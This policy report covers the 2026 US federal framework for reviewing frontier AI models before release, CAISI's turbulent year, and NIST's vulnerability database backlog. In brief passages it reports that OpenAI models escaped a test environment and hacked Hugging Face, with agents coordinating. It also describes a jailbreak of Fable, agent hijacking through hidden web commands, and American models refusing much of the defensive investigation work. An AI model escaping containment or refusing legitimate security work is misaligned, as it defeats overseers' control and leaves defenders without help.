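The comment period for the second draft opened on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. NIST then dismissed dozens of probationary employees, who are recent hires with little job protection. The institute was especially exposed because it had done much of its hiring in 2024, but it is unclear how many of its staff were dismissed.

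In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page titled with the center's newer name from autumn 2026, lists its tasks. The center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of foreign adversaries, looks for hidden backdoors in the foreign models, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the government considers burdensome.

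The center leads only *unclassified* evaluations of national-security risks, which limits its role in a release standard. If a threshold depends on classified tests, as the one in Executive Order 14409 does, the center does not lead those tests, even if its staff know how to run them.

A lapse in federal funding then closed much of the government from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and sent many NIST employees home. The shutdown could explain a delay of about six weeks, plus the time it took to restart interrupted work. By December, according to NIST, the center was hosting its foreign counterparts in San Diego to compare methods of automated testing. On 30 January 2026, the center published the draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guideline on automated benchmark tests.

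In March 2026 the center also agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate models on a platform where those agencies try out AI. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the center would help choose and interpret benchmarks, and test models on real federal work. The government needs no new law to decline to buy a model that tests badly, but the company could still release that model to everyone else.

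### The disruptions of 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. If they were right, the removal was unrelated to his technical ability, and the center may have trouble recruiting because experience at a frontier developer can count against a candidate.

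Chris Fall took over and resigned after about three months. The head of NIST then became the center's acting director as well, and still held both posts when the Associated Press reported on the center on 8 November.

In May the center announced it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told it to remove the announcement while the administration completed its executive order on frontier models. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department took down the section of its website describing the agreements without explanation. Neither outlet reports that the agreements ended, and the center could have kept testing the companies' models without saying so.

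A broader instruction followed in June, the week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The center kept evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The instruction was part of a dispute over who should do the testing. Some officials were upset with Cairncross and thought the order had given a new group work the center already did. A national-security memo the White House published at about the same time named security officials in its section on AI threats and left the center out.

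The dispute affects whether the center's findings are published. As a civilian body, the center had been able to share them with outside researchers, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. Outsiders can correct a test only if they can see how it worked, as OpenAI's engineers could when they studied the ARC-AGI-3 game records.

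In September Trump signed an order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports. By mid-October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its list of tasks remained essentially as Lutnick had written it in 2025.

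### What the center went on publishing

In July the center published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's list of the center's publications also includes later work on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad.

The list includes no new assessment of an American company's model after the June instruction. It is unclear how much the instruction changed, though, because the model assessments listed for the year before it also concerned Chinese models. The officials may have exempted foreign models. They may instead have lifted the halt within weeks, but this fits less well with the fact that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

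The summer's assessments are also evidence of what the staff could do. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone could download, on 16 June, and NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. The center judged the model's overall capability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, about four months before GLM-5.2. An official deciding how long to restrict a model would want to know this, because the restriction does less good once an equivalent is freely available.

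The staff compared models on a scale where 400 additional points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91%. NIST (2026) includes 95% intervals around the estimates to show how uncertain the rankings are. The center also found that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that users who run their own copy can get around its safeguards.

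The work on Kimi K3 was faster still. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released, so the two governments' testers seem to have finished within 11 days. In an earlier assessment, published before the halt, the center put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

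### Did a stop-work order reach the standards work?

There is no good evidence of a stop-work order at the center. The Wall Street Journal's account of the June instruction does not mention one, and neither does Transformer's July account, in which two people familiar with the center said it was still testing frontier models and doing research. A particular team may have received an order that went unreported, but it cannot have covered all the work on guidelines, because the center issued a new guideline that autumn.

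The new guideline was the set of ten practices for incidents with AI agents, which the center wrote with the NSA and CISA. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* dates it to 16 October 2026 and explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed, so the definition excludes agents hijacked in this way.

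The practices resemble a process standard. Operators should give an agent only the access it needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway and be able to shut it down quickly. They should also assess the risks before starting a training run or an evaluation.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST was planning further work in the same area. The agency intends to update its main guide to computer security incidents, possibly adding a separate part on AI misuse and malfunctions, and to set up a task group on monitoring and containing agents. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind these plans. The plans make it unlikely that NIST was under a general order to suspend work on AI standards.

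### The guidelines and their dates

The center's guidelines fared differently depending on their subject. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the dates of the comment periods for AI 800-1.

| Document and subject | Public draft | Comments closed | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, managing misuse risk | July 2024 | 9 September 2024 | replaced by a second draft |
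| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | 15 January 2025 | 15 March 2025 | none known |
| NIST AI 800-2, automated benchmark tests | 30 January 2026 | 31 March 2026 | none known |
| NIST AI 800-3, statistics for evaluations | none known | no comment period known | 17 February 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-4, monitoring after deployment | none known | no comment period known | February or March 2026, judging by its place in NIST's list |
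| Key practices for agent incidents | none known | no comment period known | 16 October 2026 |

The two guidelines that went out for public comment have no known final version, while the other three documents apparently appeared without a comment round. Those three also carry less political risk. Developers have little reason to fear AI 800-4, which collects findings about current practice from workshops and published research. The same is true of AI 800-3, which was written for NIST and concerns how to analyze test scores (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*).

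AI 800-3 is relevant to anyone who sets a threshold because it distinguishes a model's score on a particular test from its expected accuracy on all similar questions. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has scored 80% on that test, but its accuracy on all similar questions is less certain, since a different 100 might have been harder. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the report, evaluators need different calculations for the two measures. The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that can separate a model's ability from the difficulty of each question. If the evaluator specifies them correctly, they can estimate the uncertainty more precisely.

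The draft of AI 800-2 is more practical and explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST suggests that benchmark tests are especially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money. The center expected to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

### Which delays have a known cause

Officials above the center ordered the May announcement removed and stopped the publication of assessments. More staff would not have prevented either action, because the center had already written the announcement and was still producing the assessments.

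The missing final version of AI 800-1 is harder to explain. The staff took about four months to turn comments on the first draft into a second. At that pace they would have finished the next version in July 2025, but it was still unpublished in early November 2026, almost 20 months after the second comment period closed. Staff losses in early 2025 may have contributed, but the center found people to write AI 800-2 and run its evaluations the following winter, so a general shortage cannot be the whole explanation. The change of policy is at least as plausible a cause, because the draft came from an outgoing administration and the new mandate gave greater weight to security and to competition with China. No public statement by NIST establishes the cause.

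AI 800-2 may not be late. Its comment period closed seven months before the Associated Press report, and seven months could be ordinary drafting time for a government guideline. But two directors left in that time. A new director might want to review the guideline before approving it, and an acting director with another agency to run might take longer. The layoffs and the shutdown of 2025 came before the draft and could have delayed its first appearance, but there is no earlier published deadline to measure a delay against.

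### Money and recruitment

Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the center. If an employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. When the loan runs out, the center's funding will fall by a third unless Congress or another agency makes up the difference.

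The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill whose text the House Science Committee worked through in the last week of June 2026, would raise the center's funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted an amount closer to the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act, but a House rule kept them to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, expects that $20 million would let the center do roughly what it does now, somewhat better.

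The bill's other provisions may matter more than the money. The administration set the center's present tasks, so a later administration could drop them. The bill would write them into law. It would also commission a study of whether to give the center more authority and whether to move it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into an agency of its own. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy also has supercomputing agreements with AI companies.

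Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has talked of recruiting people for tours of duty, or limited periods of government service. This could bring in people with recent frontier experience, who may accept lower pay for a year or two. But the work can take longer than that. AI 800-1 had been in progress for more than two years by autumn 2026, so an expert who joined for two years when the first draft appeared would have left before a final version. A center that relied on such recruits would need permanent staff who understood the reasons for earlier drafting choices.

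### Too little capacity, or too little authority?

The center's budget, its vacant directorship and the departures reported by the Associated Press are some evidence that it lacks capacity. AI experts told the Wall Street Journal that it was underfunded compared with similar groups abroad. There is also some evidence from its tests. According to Transformer, the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with finding none. The American testers may have found less, or they may have reported their findings privately.

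Transformer argued in July 2026 that the center has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. Its main example is the decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable. The center seems to have tested the model days before the company took it offline, and Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities. Even so, Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest among senior officials and business leaders. No federal agency or frontier developer has a legal duty to act on the center's findings.

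The events of 2026 mostly support Transformer's view. The staff could assess a new Chinese model in a few weeks, and the order to stop publishing came from people outside the center. Doubling the number of testers would not have given their findings more weight in the export decision. The capacity argument is stronger for work that takes sustained effort, such as finding more vulnerabilities in each model or replacing test tasks that become too easy. It may also have become stronger since July, because Fall resigned after Transformer praised the center's talent.

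Developers' praise for the center also calls for some caution. In June, OpenAI asked the government to give the center more resources and responsibilities, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the center was capable of sophisticated testing. But OpenAI is not a neutral judge of who should write a release standard, because it would have to comply with that standard. It has worked with the center since 2024 and has reason to prefer it to security agencies, which might hold up a release. Lehane may still be right about the staff, since few people outside the center have seen as much of their work.

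### The line to the White House

Officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

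Both could happen, since the same officials who can get a finding in front of the president can also keep it from the public. An informal arrangement makes it harder to tell which they are doing, because no published rule states who may change or delay a report. For a release standard, the danger is that a developer could privately appeal a test result to the White House before the testers finish explaining it.

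It is also unclear how the center relates to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press does not identify the Force as the office the center now reports to. Trump formed the Force in autumn 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Emil Michael of the Department of War, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. None of them comes from NIST or the rest of the Commerce Department. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the Force has no statutory authority, so it could not by itself give the center the legal powers it lacks.

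After that report appeared, members of the Force met six companies to discuss the voluntary safety accord they had signed in September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards in place for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters does not mention any role for the center in writing or checking those standards.

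## The 2026 federal framework for reviewing models before release

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design a review of frontier models before release. Within four weeks, before the agencies had finished, government pressure had led one developer to withdraw two models and another to limit a third model to approved customers. The White House announced that the framework was complete by the deadline, but kept it private. Outsiders have to piece it together from the order and accounts from people familiar with the briefings.

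### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gives several agencies two jobs. In the first, the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which takes part through the director of NIST.

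Under the order, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to designating a particular model. Mingyan Liu, who analyzed the order for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, takes it to mean designating a model. If it means only setting the threshold, the order does not name anyone to apply that threshold to individual models. On either reading, the director is not required to consult NIST, which houses the government's civilian testers. NIST therefore has a guaranteed part in designing the process but not in the determination.

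The second job was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer could ask the government whether a model under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules protecting confidentiality and intellectual property. The government and the developer would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

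The order's 30-day access period comes before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though press reports often describe it as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so a developer could wait much more than 30 days before selling it to everyone. An earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico.

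Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review overran. It does not specify what should happen if the reviewers conclude that a model is dangerous. Crossing the threshold leads to a request for access, but it does not require the developer to add a safeguard or delay the release, as a threshold in a release standard would.

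The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the order's deadlines. By 2 July, agencies had to prioritize defending national-security and military computer systems, issue directives for civilian ones, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and look for grant money for AI tools that detect such vulnerabilities. The benchmarking process and the framework were due on 1 August.

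The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmark. Its only recruitment provision expands hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal program for technologists. These specialists could help design a realistic attack, but would not necessarily know how to get a frontier model to perform its best when attempting it.

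### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable is for wide public use, while Mythos has some safeguards lifted, as Reuters explains in *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, published by TechCentral. On 12 June, days after the launch, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both.

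According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from five Democratic U.S. senators, the directive took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours.

The department cited a national-security concern but did not disclose what it was. According to the senators, a later account described it as the discovery of a narrow *jailbreak*, a limited way around the model's safeguards. The public does not know what help the model gave, how many attempts it took or whether rival models would have given the same help. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

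Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who also works for an AI security company, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed there was a basis for the directive, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He may be right, but experts have not seen the finding behind the directive, so they cannot refute it.

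The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report by The Information that Anthropic worked with the government to look for flaws in Fable before the launch. Officials reportedly raised no objection when the company announced its plans, and the jailbreak may have come to light only afterwards. The Decoder also considers Anthropic's bad relations with the Pentagon a likely factor. The Pentagon had classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused access for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

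On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to some trusted US organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. But the department and Anthropic negotiated in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company fixed a weakness or officials changed their minds.

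### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. It limited the new model to roughly 20 customers at the government's request. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to proceed until more agencies agreed. This meant that even a company willing to comply could not easily tell which agencies had to agree.

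The known technical evidence came from OpenAI, which showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities. The company publicly claimed that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it fell below the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged that combining the model with other tools could create unforeseen risks. The government has not published any test results of its own that would explain the restriction.

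Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis," while the White House said in early July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. Both statements can be true, because choosing the first customers is different from authorizing the general release. It is unclear whether OpenAI was free to refuse. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) observes that, after what happened to Fable, AI companies needed to keep the government happy.

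The restricted phase lasted two weeks. Altman did not oppose extensive safety testing, but he objected to the government "picking the customers." OpenAI worried that a permanent arrangement like this would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses and cybersecurity professionals.

### What a written standard would have settled

The senators asked six officials nine questions about these decisions. They asked which agencies decide, under what legal authority, and how a company can submit evidence and appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a weakness the developer can fix, and a capability that is unacceptable in itself.

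A written standard would have settled that last question before the Commerce Department acted. It might have allowed an emergency suspension only if the jailbreak worked in at least one attempt in ten and elicited help with an attack when other public models refused to provide that help. For anything less serious, it might have given Anthropic 72 hours to fix the weakness. For GPT-5.6, it could have named one official to speak for all the agencies, listed the qualifications for early customers and set an end date for the restricted phase.

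Such a standard would not necessarily have been more lenient. If it had required outsiders to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, they might have found the jailbreak, which would have delayed the model. Customers would then have waited for a new product, which is less disruptive than suddenly losing one they had begun to rely on.

### What is known of the finished framework

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official announced on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline. The next day, staff briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text may not have been final, since Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) describes the companies as reviewing a current draft.

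Reports differ on how much of the framework the companies had seen. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that leading developers had not yet seen details, but Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that the White House had shared a draft and the industry had sent back edits. The draft may have reached only some companies, or only some of their staff. Attendees at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely largely on memory.

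The fullest description of the framework comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. They said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but that it does not clearly define either term. One source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to telling companies, "you know what I mean."

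The table compares what is public with what a release standard needs to specify.

| Element | What is public | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed-source models with advanced cyber capabilities | Precise definition (unpublished) |
| Stages of release | Government first, then trusted partners | Length of the partner stage (unpublished) |
| Test tasks, harness, attempts and scoring | They concern cyber capabilities | All details (classified) |
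| Threshold and margin for error | The NSA director has the final say on the threshold, the designation or both | The values (classified) |
| Safeguards | Nothing about what a developer must add | Whether the framework requires any (unpublished) |
| Testers and their access | Officials from several offices; secure storage and access logs | Names of the offices; access to a version without safeguards (unpublished) |
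| Decision and deadline | Up to 30 days | When the period starts; what happens when it ends (unpublished) |
| Appeal | The order gives no right enforceable in court | Whether the agencies offer another route (unpublished) |
| Updates and incidents | No process for public incident reports | Rules for retesting; expiry date (unpublished) |

The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process. It does not classify the framework or require anyone to publish it, so the White House chose to withhold the unpublished items.

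Excluding open models leaves a large gap, since CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 showed that open models can have strong cyber capabilities. An American framework cannot make a Chinese company submit its model, and reviewing only American open models might put their developers at a disadvantage. Sources also told Axios that the framework does not restrict open models after release, though a restriction at that point would do little good because users would already have copies.

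During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A 30-day limit on access would not prevent a similar accident during training or testing before the review.

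Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Submitting late makes the results more relevant, because later versions can be more capable, as the UK AI Security Institute found with Mythos Preview. But it also leaves developers little time to fix any problems the testers find.

### What has appeared since September

The framework was still unpublished when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September, and no public version is known to have appeared by early December. ExecutiveGov reports that in October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued related guidance, a set of voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents, which advises operators to notify the government. This partly addresses the complaint about incident reporting, but it doesn't require operators to tell the public.

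The White House Accord that six companies signed in September covers their internal controls and outside audits but does not describe how the government reviews a model. The Super Intelligence Force may provide more detail. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, which would be about the beginning of February 2027.

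### Would publication help attackers?

The White House has not made a detailed public case for secrecy and did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. A defender could argue that published cyber thresholds would show foreign intelligence services which capabilities worry the United States most. Published test tasks would also lose their value, since developers could train models on them.

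The argument about test tasks is sound, and the argument about thresholds is convincing for some details, such as a test based on a real power company's defenses. But an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning when the 30 days begin or who hears an appeal.

Many critics accept some secrecy. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers review before release reasonable in principle and would keep some technical details classified. She notes that export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, backed by classified tests. Developers could then predict, before finishing a training run, whether to expect a review.

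De Mooy acknowledges that such a screen would be crude. She also warns that tests of one model may miss what several agents can do together. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated their actions.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If a classified harness discarded a model's reasoning, as the ARC-AGI-3 harness did, the NSA might underestimate a dangerous model, and few people would be able to notice. The order does allow agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." Agencies could use this provision to let cleared outsiders check the harness, but it is not known whether they do.

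### Does secrecy favor large companies?

On 9 September, 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. The organizations accept in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government may have to withhold parts of it. They argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could let the big firms shape the rules in their own favor. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a similar warning that the federal government may be quietly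 deciding who gets a head start.

For now, small developers may be at little disadvantage, because people familiar with the framework expect it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The disadvantage would become serious if a small company built a model near the threshold, because it would have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without having heard the rules its larger rivals already knew. Some such companies might decline, and the government would then miss models it wanted to test.

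The choice of trusted partners affects many more companies. A security firm that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can find vulnerabilities and sell repairs that they cannot. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with access in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in June that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model. Whether allied governments can qualify is also unclear, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

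Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime." This overstates the order's legal force, since it rules out mandatory licensing and lets developers decline a review. But the Fable directive showed that the government could restrict a model by other means, so companies may treat a voluntary review as mandatory.

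### The NSA's two roles

Defenders of the NSA's involvement have a good case. The agency knows how skilled attackers work, and it has secure facilities and staff cleared to see classified information. CAISI could not run the order's benchmark under its present mandate, which is limited to unclassified tests. But the NSA's expertise in hacking does not guarantee experience in eliciting a frontier model's full capability, and the number of its staff with that experience is not public.

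The objection to having the NSA both set and apply the test is that nobody independent checks the result. A test harness that keeps a model from showing its full capabilities could let a dangerous model through, and a threshold set too low could burden a harmless one. The agencies that must consult with the director offer some protection, but they helped write the test or take part in the same review.

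The framework's supporters also worry that heavier review would slow useful releases. People who defend computer networks need strong models too. The senators say that after the July attack, Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused much of the work. They also report that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Fable directive, though a single share price is weak evidence that customers changed suppliers.

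The harm from a delay depends on how long it lasts. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. Compared with a 30-day review, a 90-day review would therefore leave defenders much further behind attackers who had other new models.

De Mooy would allow the developer to release the model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would limit delay, but it would also reward a developer for giving testers access late or answering questions slowly. The rule would work better if the period began only once the testers had everything they needed.

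### Research centers as outside assessors

Liu proposes to separate the testing from the decision. Her proposal, published in full in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), would give the testing to *federally funded research and development centers*, which the government pays for and universities or nonprofits usually run. She names four that already do classified cyber or machine-learning work, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

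The procedure would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a center.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. It sends a classified report stating whether the model exceeds each threshold, does not exceed it, or remains undetermined.
5. The NSA director decides whether to designate the model.

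The "undetermined" category is useful because testing with few attempts can leave a wide margin of error. But the proposal does not specify what the director should do with a model in that category.

Liu's proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services. Independent assessors examine a service and write a report, and a government official decides whether to accept the risk. Like these assessors, the research centers would have no power to block a release.

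Liu suggests planning for $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, and calls for a formal estimate. The centers would need 38–58 staff-years annually for 15–30 evaluations.

| Work | Staff-years per year |
|---|---|
| Testing models | 20–30 |
| Building and running secure test systems | 12–18 |
| Writing and delivering reports | 6–10 |

Each evaluation would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million to run. The testers would have about one staff-year for each model, or 12 people working for a month. Congress limits the Defense Department to 6,053 staff-years at such centers, so the proposal would use less than 1% of that limit. The department could start with a smaller one-year pilot.

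Liu chose the research centers over CAISI partly because CAISI's budget is too small to test so many models within 30 days. That reason is weak, because the centers would also need new money. Their proposed running costs are two to five times CAISI's annual appropriation of $10 million, and that money could expand CAISI instead. Her stronger reason is that the order keeps authority with the security agencies, and the research centers can already work inside the agencies' classified system.

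The centers would be more independent of developers than of the government. Their agreements restrict outside work, so AI companies could not easily influence them with contracts. But the agencies that sponsor them also help carry out the order, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would assign and fund the tests. Liu concedes that the centers are not perfectly insulated. They could catch a faulty test run but would have less freedom to challenge a badly chosen threshold. Because their reports would be classified, the public could not use them to check the test runs or the thresholds.

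Under a separate recommendation, NIST would take public comments and then publish criteria for trusted partners. This would cost $2.5 million initially and less than $1 million a year for later revisions. Applicants would have to show that they serve critical infrastructure, can protect the model and will log its use. A commercial relationship with the developer could not be the basis for selection. Liu cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership that CISA set up in 2021 without clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisers later urged it to clarify how others could join.

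## What staff shortages, stoppages and turnover do to technical work

Within two years CAISI lost staff, two directors and permission to publish its model assessments. These events overlapped, so no one can tell from the center's record how much damage each one did. Older technical agencies provide better measurements of such damage, including NIST, which houses CAISI and runs a database that fell badly behind in 2024.

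### The vulnerability database

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes known flaws in software and hardware so that security teams can decide what to repair first. New entries come through a program that CISA sponsors. Contract analysts at NIST then add a severity score, the type of flaw and a machine-readable list of affected products, a step NIST calls *enrichment*. Until 2024, the analysts generally kept up with new entries.

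The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the 2024 disruption to January 2021, when a larger company bought the database's contractor. Only a small business could hold the contract, so the firm could not compete for the renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022. CISA had supplied nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, about half the database's funding, but gave nothing for 2024. The contract lapsed in February 2024 and analysis almost stopped. NIST awarded a new contract in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November, so capacity was reduced for nine months.

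At the start of June 2024, the backlog was about 13,000 vulnerabilities. NIST had publicly promised to clear it by the end of September, which required processing about 6,200 a month. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The Office of Inspector General estimated that a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed 5,300. The 6,200 target implies that about 3,000 new entries were arriving each month, so such a team would have missed the deadline but could have cleared the backlog in about six months. The backlog had grown to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

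Lost training time cannot explain all of that growth. Managers also gave the analysts other tasks, such as answering emails, and the number of submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). The Office of Inspector General expects more than 60,000 submissions in 2026, or 5,000 a month. A full team processing 5,300 a month would then shrink the backlog by at most 300 entries a month, and would need more than seven years to clear 27,000. The lapse started the backlog, but rising demand would probably have created one later.

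The Office of Inspector General reports that the division chief was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST's lawyers reply that the division did ask, and that NIST found one-time sums of $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025 while its laboratory budget was shrinking. Each sum replaced a little over half of CISA's contribution. NIST's leaders moved money to the new contract only after analysis had stopped for more than a month.

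CISA began its own enrichment program in May 2024, using the same contractor. NIST did not use CISA's data until March 2025, because its system could not show which agency had done the work. Analysts at the two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 tasks. In December 2024 CISA stopped compiling the lists of affected products, partly because this was the slowest part of the job. That left NIST as the only government source for the lists.

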